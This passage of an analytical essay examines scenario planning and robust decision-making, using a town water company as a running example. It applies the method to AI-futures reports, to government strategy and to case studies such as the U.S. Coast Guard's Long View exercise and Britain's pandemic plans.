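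Counting the scenarios that share a need would be especially misleading with this set. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall highly unrealistic, and they think human control of superintelligence is highly unlikely, at least if it arrives soon. They therefore don't expect three of their five scenarios. A need found only in those three would appear in most of the scenarios but might well never arise.

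Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort policies into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Governments would normally carry out the no-regrets actions and only prepare the necessary bets, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota say it may be necessary to carry out both as soon as possible. They think it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans for AGI or superintelligence, even if there were only a 5% chance of either arriving within five years.

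That is a good argument for having plans, which cost little, but a weaker one for carrying them all out. The 5% is the chance that the danger arises, and a government also has to consider the chance that its policy works. If a treaty had a one in ten chance of preventing the loss once the danger arose, the overall chance of it doing so would be only 0.5%. The treaty could still be worth its cost, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the costs of acting now as relatively modest without estimating them.

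Some of the bets also conflict. For AI Stall, the report recommends removing regulatory obstacles so that people adopt AI quickly. For Precarious Precipice, it recommends international limits on how far societies automate, if needed. A government can't fully do both, so it has to judge which scenario is more likely or wait for evidence of which one is emerging.

Governments don't seem to be overreacting to the severe scenarios so far. Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 covers the economic benefits of adopting AI at length but doesn't mention security, according to the introduction to da Mota's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*.

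Looking for what recurs across scenarios is still a sensible start, because people can claim an enormous loss for almost any scenario. But planners should keep a second list of the worst event in each scenario, whether or not it appears in any other. They can then judge each event by how much preparing for it would cost, how likely the preparation is to work, and how probable the event must be for the preparation to break even.

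### Futures that nobody wrote down

In all four of the water company's scenarios, the river works can't meet demand. Suppose the manager therefore builds a large store of treated water inside the town. Then a hard winter bursts the pipes under forty streets, and none of the scenarios had included pipe failure. Thousands of homes have no water, even though the works is running and the store is full.

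Decision theorists call this *unawareness*, which means failing to consider a possible event, action or outcome that matters to the decision. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) mention a possible defence of robust actions, which is that an action that performs acceptably in every known scenario may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones. They aren't sure whether they endorse this argument, and the burst pipes show why it is doubtful. It works if the unknown scenarios resemble the known ones. The store would help in a cyberattack on the works, as it does in the known scenarios, but it doesn't help when the pipes fail.

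The social effects of AI have already surprised people who predicted the technology well. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes an essay about 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions were very accurate, but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. AI companions surprised most observers, while AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments need resilience, meaning the ability to respond quickly to effects nobody foresaw.

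For the water company, resilience might mean an emergency fund, staff who can do several jobs, and an agreement with neighbouring companies to lend repair crews. Planners who sort preparations by scenario can easily undervalue these measures. The CIGI report lists stockpiles and non-digital backup systems as bets on Rogue ASI alone. Both would also help after a solar storm that cut off electricity for weeks, a scenario the report doesn't include.

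A payoff table can't show how large a general reserve should be, because it has no column for the events the reserve is meant to cover. Past surprises give a rough idea. Suppose that over twenty years the company had three emergencies that were in nobody's plans, each costing £200,000. Unplanned emergencies have then cost £30,000 a year on average. If a reserve would halve that cost, it is worth up to £15,000 a year. It would be worth more if the worst surprise hasn't happened yet, which is hard to rule out after only twenty years.

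The list of actions may be incomplete too. Helgeson describes two suggestions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Planners can choose from the options they have, or postpone the decision and look for more, perhaps with a temporary fix in the meantime. A two-year tanker contract, for example, would cost the manager little and give her time to find something better than a desalination plant.

### When preparation changes the future

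A payoff table also assumes that the planner's choice doesn't affect which scenario happens. One piece of advice built into decision theory, Helgeson writes, is to describe the possible states of the world so that they don't depend on the available actions. The weather doesn't depend on what the water company builds, but a rival government may respond to the preparations it sees.

Suppose a government is considering a crash programme to build advanced AI in case a rival starts one. If the rival races, the government loses 100 without the programme and 60 with it. If the rival doesn't race, the government loses nothing either way, ignoring the programme's cost. The programme therefore does at least as well as doing nothing in both scenarios. But if starting it raises the chance that the rival races from 20% to 40%, the expected loss rises from 20 to 24.

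The solution is to redraw the scenarios so that they describe how the rival would respond:

| Kind of rival | Chance | Loss without the programme | Loss with the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races whatever the government does | 20% | 100 | 60 |
| Races only if the government does | 20% | 0 | 60 |
| Never races | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The programme no longer looks safe, because it reduces the expected loss only if a rival that would race in response is less than two-thirds as likely as one that would race anyway. Intelligence analysts may not know whether this condition holds, but the table shows that they need to investigate it.

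Participants in the CIGI workshop worried about this kind of response. The group that discussed a single American superintelligence thought nuclear confrontation was the main risk, and one participant suggested that an adversary might start one before the gap in power grew too large. The group also thought perceptions would matter more than whether anyone had built a superintelligence. In that case, even a failing crash programme could provoke an attack.

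The report recommends that rival powers agree on protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation" to prevent sudden escalation. Such protocols might make each side's behaviour easier to predict, but a country that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres, which would make its progress harder to judge. The workshop considered the possibility that a country would pretend to destroy its superintelligence and continue in secret.

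Publishing a scenario may also affect whether it comes true. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, read *AI 2027*. A story about a race with China could encourage a politician to slow down or to race harder, and nobody can observe what he would have done without reading it. Narayanan and Kapoor are open about wanting to influence events, calling their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

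None of this is a reason to avoid preparing. Some preparation makes a bad scenario less likely, as when the water company pays for inspections of the chemical store upstream. When two measures are otherwise similar, a government should choose the one that a rival is less likely to mistake for an attack, such as better detection of new viruses, which threatens nobody.

### Agreeing for different reasons

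The farmers upstream and the residents of the town might all vote for a new reservoir, even though the farmers want to empty it onto their fields in August and the residents want it full then. Once it is built, they will probably argue every summer about how to use the water.

The two camps behind the joint essay on AI have different accounts of how technology changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor say a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is surprisingly hard to find. Each view is coherent, so someone who takes pieces from both may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They think AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, and that obstacles outside the technology will keep deployment slow even if AI improves its own design. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the other camp calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". It expects AI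 to start improving itself within two to ten years and eventually to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do are irrelevant.

Both camps want independent audits, but that agreement doesn't settle what the government should do with the results. Suppose auditors report that a company's AI has tripled the speed of the company's research. The *AI 2027* camp would probably want the government to step in immediately. Some of its members have since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, according to Axios. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably put more effort into limiting where people use the system and what it can control. To them, controlling AI without solving alignment doesn't seem particularly hard, though they accept, in a passage that Asterisk quotes, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start to improve itself.

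The camps disagree about whether scenarios are useful. When the *AI 2027* group asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer, because they think that kind of forecasting is meaningful only within the other group's worldview. A workshop that begins by asking everyone to write a scenario for 2040 therefore favors the *AI 2027* group's view.

Stating the goal more abstractly can keep both camps in agreement. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people need to keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI, and that this requires a stable global security architecture. Few people in either camp would object, but the camps are likely to disagree again when somebody has to decide what the architecture forbids.

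Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply that common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs. Even the measures both camps support will be hard to achieve, and people can support a law for different reasons. But the supporters should write the operating rules before they build anything. For the reservoir, that means deciding how much water must remain on 1 August, and for audits, which findings lead to which response and who decides. If the camps can't agree on those rules, the audits may still be worth having for the information alone.

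### The case for stating probabilities

Most of these problems would be easier to handle with probabilities, but many planners refuse to give them. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) notes that National Grid, which then ran Britain's electricity system, published its energy scenarios without probabilities. Bayesians, who think a rational person should express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, reply that such planners are using probabilities anyway.

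Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a version of this objection, though they think planners may be able to answer it. Suppose a planner measures robustness by the share of scenarios in which an action is acceptable. Like probabilities, these shares lie between 0 and 1, the whole set has a share of 1, and the shares of two groups that don't overlap add up. A planner who picks the action with the largest share therefore makes the same choice as someone who thinks all the scenarios are equally likely and cares only about whether the action is acceptable.

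RAND compared revised plans for the Southern California water agency by counting the futures in which each plan failed. One plan failed in about 30 futures and another in 25. If those 25 futures were much more likely than the 30, the plan with fewer failures would be riskier.

Bayesians can also work backwards from a choice to the probabilities that would justify it. If a boom and a spill are equally likely in the manager's original payoff table, storage has the highest expected benefit only if the chance of Dry decades is between about 17% and 30%. Below that range the pipeline is better, and above it the desalination plant is. If the manager builds storage without mentioning probabilities, she is spending the town's money as if the chance were in that range, and her board would want to know if she thinks it is 50%.

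The same is true of many other tables. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, any decision rule that isn't dominated by another is the best rule, or very nearly the best, for some set of probabilities. Bayesians conclude that planners might as well state the probabilities, because colleagues can then challenge them and correct them in light of later events.

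### The case for ranges, and for waiting

The wrong scenarios lead to failure, just as wrong probabilities do, so some defenders of scenarios overstate their case. For example, Shavazipour and Stewart (2023) write in *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making* that planners should use scenarios instead of probabilities because wrong probabilities lead to failure.

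In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) argue more carefully that trying to maximise expected benefit may be self-deceptive when uncertainty is severe. They recommend deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Bayesians can still object that measuring how wide a set is requires weighting the circumstances in it.

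A better reply is that Wald's result shows only that the manager acts as if the chance of drought were between 17% and 30%. It doesn't show that she believes this, or that she would have chosen better by writing down 23%. The written figure could also do harm if the council later used it to design a flood barrier without anyone having checked it for that purpose.

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares decisions that treat estimated probabilities as true with decisions that allow for errors in the estimates, over every possible set of true probabilities. Trusting the estimates gave the poorest worst-case result, but did better than a cautious rule when the true probabilities were more favourable. The best worst-case result came at a caution level of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the most cautious rule wasn't the safest. Cai similarly criticises worst-case rules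 in climate economics for often giving decisions that are too conservative.

Planners can avoid false precision by giving ranges for probabilities and for how much people value each outcome. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) does this for a decision about eradicating an invasive species. The ranges may be too wide to identify a single best action, but they can still rule out actions that are bad for every value in the ranges. Planners can also use partial information, as Anderson and Zachary suggest, by pairing each core scenario with an extreme version they are confident is less likely and by setting a minimum probability for any scenario they don't want to neglect.

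In a study described by Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two in 1,611 versions of the future. They brought in probabilities only at the end, when they mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of high damage from climate change and of an economy that departs from standard assumptions about learning and economies of scale. The combination was better than the tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or large. A minister could use the map without a precise figure for either probability.

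Helgeson explains why it can help to wait before assigning probabilities. In a simplified example about Boston's reservoirs, the goal is to meet demand fully with at least 95% reliability. Analysts first work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss that goal. This divides the future into two states, "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then only have to judge how likely the "too dry" state is, instead of giving probabilities for many climate variables. Their answer should be more reliable because the question is simpler.

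Knowing the probability that the future will be "too dry" doesn't tell planners how bad the shortage would be, because "too dry" includes futures in which the reservoirs are 90% reliable and others in which they are 30% reliable. The dividing line also depends on the 95% goal and on the choice to start with the existing reservoirs. That choice gives one option a special status before anyone has compared it with the others. Helgeson answers that analysts can repeat the exercise with a different option as the starting point.

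Waiting doesn't remove the hidden weights either. In a study of water in Southern California, which Helgeson also describes, analysts identified a group of simulated futures, called "Rapid Growth", in which the original plan failed 61% of the time. Suppose experts agreed that Rapid Growth had a 30% chance. Multiplying 30% by 61% gives an 18% chance of failure from this cause, but this calculation assumes that all the simulated futures in the group are equally likely.

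The Bayesians therefore seem to be right that planners can't avoid weights altogether, though most of those weights needn't be precise, as their opponents argue. A planner should say which probabilities the choice depends on and give a range for each. The water manager has to say whether the chance of Dry decades is below 17%, above 30% or in between. If her range includes either threshold, her board knows that the right choice depends on which side of it the true chance falls.

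This dispute partly depends on what robust decision making is for. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, asks whether to read robust decision making as a new theory of what makes a decision right. Planners could instead treat it as a rule of thumb for institutions. A rule of thumb with hidden weights can still be useful if it helps organisations make better decisions than they otherwise would.

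## Whether the method improves decisions

Researchers have done little to find out whether institutions make better decisions with scenarios than without them. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenarios. Yet *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgment, and all three had tested students.

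Two of those experiments had opposite results for confidence. Business students who used scenarios became less confident in their forecasts and put wider ranges around them. Psychology students who used scenarios became more confident than a control group when forecasting things like the murder rate in Chicago. The business students knew more about what they were forecasting, and only the psychology experiment had a control group, so either difference might explain the conflict.

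The third experiment was more encouraging. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when someone presents the same facts as losses instead of gains. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People may rate a decision highly just because they worked hard on it.

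### Freight experts change their minds

Phadnis and colleagues tested people who make such decisions for a living, in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies. The agencies were deciding what roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners.

Before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three or four scenarios. Each group spent the morning discussing its scenario and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon the groups watched videos of all the scenarios and compared their votes. The experts answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

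By the end of the day, experts at a state transport department had changed 55% of their judgments about 16 investments, either in the recommendation or in how sure they were of it. At an ocean port, experts changed 70% of their judgments about 15 investments, but their average confidence hardly moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%.

The morning sessions pushed experts' opinions towards whatever suited their scenario. When experts at the port changed their judgment of an investment that their group had found useful, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgments. When the group had found the investment wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53%. This shows that scenarios influence experienced people, but the influence isn't obviously an improvement, because the experts got their scenarios at random and had no more reason to plan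 for their own than for anyone else's. A board that reads only one scenario may be swayed in the same way.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, came closer to measuring good planning. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, ranging from building specific projects to setting aside money and deciding later. The share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favouring a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%.

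None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. A day spent talking to well-informed colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios. In the third workshop, participants were also told in the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for. The researchers treated 351 pairs of answers from only 27 people as independent in their statistical tests, so the results are less certain than the tests indicate.

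At the end of the afternoon, the experts looked for agreement across the scenarios by identifying robust investments, meaning ones that were useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none. But the researchers didn't measure opinions immediately before and after this discussion, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the videos and presentations.

### Scenarios against forecasts

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, made a more direct comparison. They asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

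An earlier project description with the same title, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, proposed the more ambitious idea that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional and more adaptable options. In the experiment, scenarios changed which option people picked, but if both groups explored the options similarly, the results give that idea little support.

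The fishery experiment comes closer than the others to testing the method, because Gong and colleagues measured how often people chose a robust strategy. It doesn't show that anyone looked for what the scenarios had in common. A person who worries about the worst case can make the same choice, just as the water manager chose storage under the worst-case rule. The experiment also doesn't show that the robust choices were better. If the forecasts were reliable, the people who followed them might have caught more fish and done no more damage.

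*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used experiments and interviews to evaluate scenario discovery, which looks for what a plan's failures have in common rather than for findings that recur across scenarios. The other experiments tested exposure to scenarios, sometimes combined with a search for agreement. None of them compared people who looked for recurring findings with people who had the same scenarios but didn't look for them.

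### When detail makes a story convincing

Scenarios can also make people's judgment worse. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test on 115 people, most of them professionals, at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension is one of the two. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for the two events together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

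This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion explains the break in relations, which makes the story easier to believe, even though each added detail can only lower its probability. Scenario writers add such details so that readers will take the story seriously.

A related problem is the *unpacking effect*, in which splitting a broad possibility into parts can lead people to give it a higher total probability. Suppose the water manager puts the chance of a shortage at 30%, then separately estimates the chance that the first shortage will come from a drought (15%), a boom (10%), a spill (12%) or a storm (8%). These add up to 45%. The larger figure may be the better one if she had forgotten about storms when she made her first estimate. But it can also be too high. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about two decades collecting experts'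 political forecasts, described exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for Canada and Japan. Some then gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than 100%, so at least some of those probabilities had to be too high.

The experts who drew on many ideas were more prone to this than those who saw everything through one big theory. That is awkward for scenario planners, because the open-minded experts were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research and are the people a facilitator would most like to invite.

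Looking for recurring findings gives some protection against the conjunction fallacy. "The river works can't meet demand" is a broader claim than any of the four stories that lead to it, so it is at least as probable as each of them. But this doesn't protect against unpacking. A manager who has just read four vivid accounts of a shortage will probably overestimate the chance of one. She should also write down the chance of no shortage, and check that all the figures add up to 100%.

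AI could make both problems worse, since a language model can produce fifty detailed stories in a few minutes. Fifty scenarios from a single model also share a source, so their agreement may provide little more evidence than one scenario would. There is little good research on this so far. When Chermack and colleagues edited a special issue on scenario planning in 2026, several papers about AI did not pass review, and none of the four research articles they published is about AI.

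### The Coast Guard before September 2001

The U.S. Coast Guard (2013) published a history of its search for strategies that work across scenarios. It began an exercise called Long View in 1998 and hired consultants to help write five scenarios for 2020. In exercises of this kind, a separate team devises strategies for each scenario. The teams then check which strategies also work, or at least do no harm, in the others.

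One strategy that came out of Long View, two years before the attacks of September 2001, was *maritime domain awareness*. It meant collecting and sharing information so that the authorities would know what was happening at sea. After the attacks, it became a central principle of the Coast Guard's work, and the Navy adopted it too.

There are reasons to be careful about counting the Coast Guard's experience as a success for scenario planning. In 1998 the Hart-Rudman Commission, a government review of national security, had already identified the value of sharing information widely, and the Long View team developed the idea for use at sea. The strategy proved valuable in a range of futures "but particularly where terrorism posed a threat", so much of its value came from those scenarios. Several scenarios included serious terrorist threats on American soil, but none had a long period of terrorism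 or war as its main theme, and reviewers later thought the exercise had treated terrorism rather academically.

There is even less reason to credit the exercise with the money. The Coast Guard took up Long View's strategies unevenly, and the biggest obstacle was that nobody had connected them to its budgeting. In October 2002 the Coast Guard began a review, which concluded that the strategies would have left it better prepared for the attacks if it had implemented them decisively. Most of the pressure to act came from the attacks. In 2002, for example, Congress required many ships to carry tracking equipment, which it would probably have done without Long View. The exercise may have given the Coast Guard a more developed plan when the money arrived. That would be useful, but much less impressive than foreseeing the threat and preparing for it.

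The next round, Evergreen, began in 2003 and produced eleven strategies. At first they had little effect. "We didn't quite have the courage to follow (or believe in) our own judgment," one senior officer said. The Coast Guard says the strategies contributed to several later reforms, including a unified command, since disbanded, for its deployable specialist teams. By the third round of Evergreen, it had stopped recommending detailed strategies and instead listed needs that recurred across the scenarios, leaving specialists to decide how to meet them.

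Outside assessments of Evergreen conflict. Scoblic's qualitative study *Learning from the Future* (2020) concluded that it had helped the Coast Guard plan for the long term while also acting in the present. According to CNAS (2022), an American defence think tank, RAND researchers found in 2020 that the Coast Guard's planning "generally" lacked obvious connections to any systematic foresight work. Both could be right, because members of the Evergreen team take its way of thinking with them when they move to other posts. This might influence decisions without leaving a trace in the planning documents, but such influence is very hard to check.

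Other organisations have had similar trouble turning scenarios into decisions. In 2006, leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios that gave a large role to commercial companies, partly because many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. In 2020 one of those companies, SpaceX, flew NASA astronauts to the space station. The centre eventually formed partnerships with industry, and Chermack and colleagues describe a study that attributes this partly to the scenarios. But an insider with more than thirty years at NASA led the study, and the companies' success might have changed the leaders' minds anyway. The same special issue includes a study of 24 large Australian companies' reports on climate scenarios. Many of the companies treated the exercise as "box-ticking", and only some could identify a concrete change in their investments, business or risk management.

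### Britain's plan for influenza

In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. It focused on coping with illness and deaths, and included too little about stopping the virus from spreading.

Part of the problem was that officials assessed each risk using a single "reasonable worst case". The one for pandemic influenza involved hundreds of thousands of deaths, while the one for an outbreak of a new infectious disease involved a few hundred at most. Covid killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, far more than in the new-disease scenario, and the influenza plans weren't designed for a virus that a government might contain with mass testing and contact tracing.

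The inquiry recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios, including how different risks might combine. It also asked them to consider how to prevent emergencies as well as how to cope with them. In January 2025 the British government agreed to use a broader range of scenarios, but the public risk register it issued that month still relied on reasonable worst cases. In autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic rehearsal. The inquiry had asked for such exercises regularly, though a single exercise rehearses only one kind of pandemic.

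The inquiry's findings give planners good reason to vary their scenarios, but much less reason to act on whatever recurs in them. Suppose officials had written three influenza scenarios and one coronavirus scenario. All four would have required protective equipment for hospital staff. Mass contact tracing would probably have appeared only in the coronavirus scenario, because influenza passes from person to person so quickly that tracing does less to slow it. A planner looking for agreement might then have dropped contact tracing, one of the measures Britain most needed in early 2020.

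The inquiry also judged the plans after it knew which virus had arrived. South Korea was better prepared to test and trace, but it had learned from a real MERS outbreak in 2015, so its record doesn't show that imagining more scenarios would have had the same effect in Britain.

### Why the records are hard to score

The Coast Guard's history can't show what the same officers would have done without Long View, and there is no similar organization to compare them with. Phadnis and colleagues argue that so many other things affect the result of a company's decision that a good result is weak evidence for the process behind it. One field study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but successful companies may have more time and money for scenarios.

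People also choose which cases to retell. Suppose an exercise produces twelve strategies, and each has an independent 15% chance of looking far-sighted within a few years, whether or not the exercise was any good. About 86% of such exercises (1 − 0.85¹²) would then have at least one apparent success to talk about. To judge Long View properly, someone would have to score all its strategies, including the ones nobody mentions now.

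Successful prevention is even harder to see. If the water company pays for inspections of the chemical store and there is no leak for twenty years, the manager can't tell whether the inspections prevented one. The manager could learn more by comparing fifty towns that inspect their stores with fifty that don't, though the towns that inspect may be more careful in other ways too.

### A fair test

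Researchers could test the search for agreement across scenarios by registering its findings before the outcomes are known. Suppose twenty water companies each write five scenarios. For each company, independent coders list ten findings that recur in at least four of the scenarios and ten that appear in only one. Each finding has to be specific enough for an outsider to judge, such as "the company will need outside water for at least a week before 2032". The researchers seal the lists until the date in each finding has passed. Judges who don't know which list a finding came from then decide whether it came true.

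It wouldn't be enough to count how often each kind of finding came true, because vague or ordinary events recur more easily and also happen more often. The researchers should therefore ask forecasters who haven't seen the scenarios to estimate the chance of every finding. Suppose their estimates average 40% for the 200 recurring findings and 20% for the 200 others:

| Result | Recurring findings that happened | Single-scenario findings that happened | What recurrence added |
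|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 | Nothing the forecasters didn't know |
| Second | 110 of 200 | 40 of 200 | Useful information |
| Third | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 | False confidence |

In all three results, the recurring findings came true more often, so a test without the forecasters would have supported the method every time. A regional drought could affect many of the companies at once, so the researchers should choose companies in different regions and treat related findings as not fully independent.

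A test of whether the method improves decisions should compare spending plans as well as predictions. Each company could register how it would spend £1 million on the recurring findings, and how it would spend the same sum if it could prioritise the worst event in a single scenario. Five years later, analysts would estimate the losses each plan would have prevented and list the emergencies that neither covered. If few emergencies occurred in that time, almost any preparation would look wasteful, so the test would need many companies or a longer period.

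A simulation would be quicker. Researchers could give teams of planners a fishery or water system to manage and randomly assign the teams to three groups. The first group would receive a forecast, the second a set of scenarios, and the third the same scenarios with instructions to look for recurring findings before choosing. All the teams would have the same background information and amount of time. The researchers would then test each team's plan in hundreds of simulated futures, including some unlike any of the scenarios. The difference in results between the second and third groups would show what looking for agreement adds, at least in that simulated world.

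Organisations that already use the method could start collecting evidence now. The joint expectations about AI from November 2025 were easy to check within a year because most of them had dates. In 2024 the U.S. Coast Guard had more than 120 experts explore scenarios set in the 2040s. It could register their findings and attach some dates before the 2040s. It could also keep the ideas it rejects. In the second round of Evergreen, senior leaders drafted 60 strategies, which the project team reduced to 13. If the Coast Guard had kept scoring the rejected drafts, it could have compared the 13 with them.
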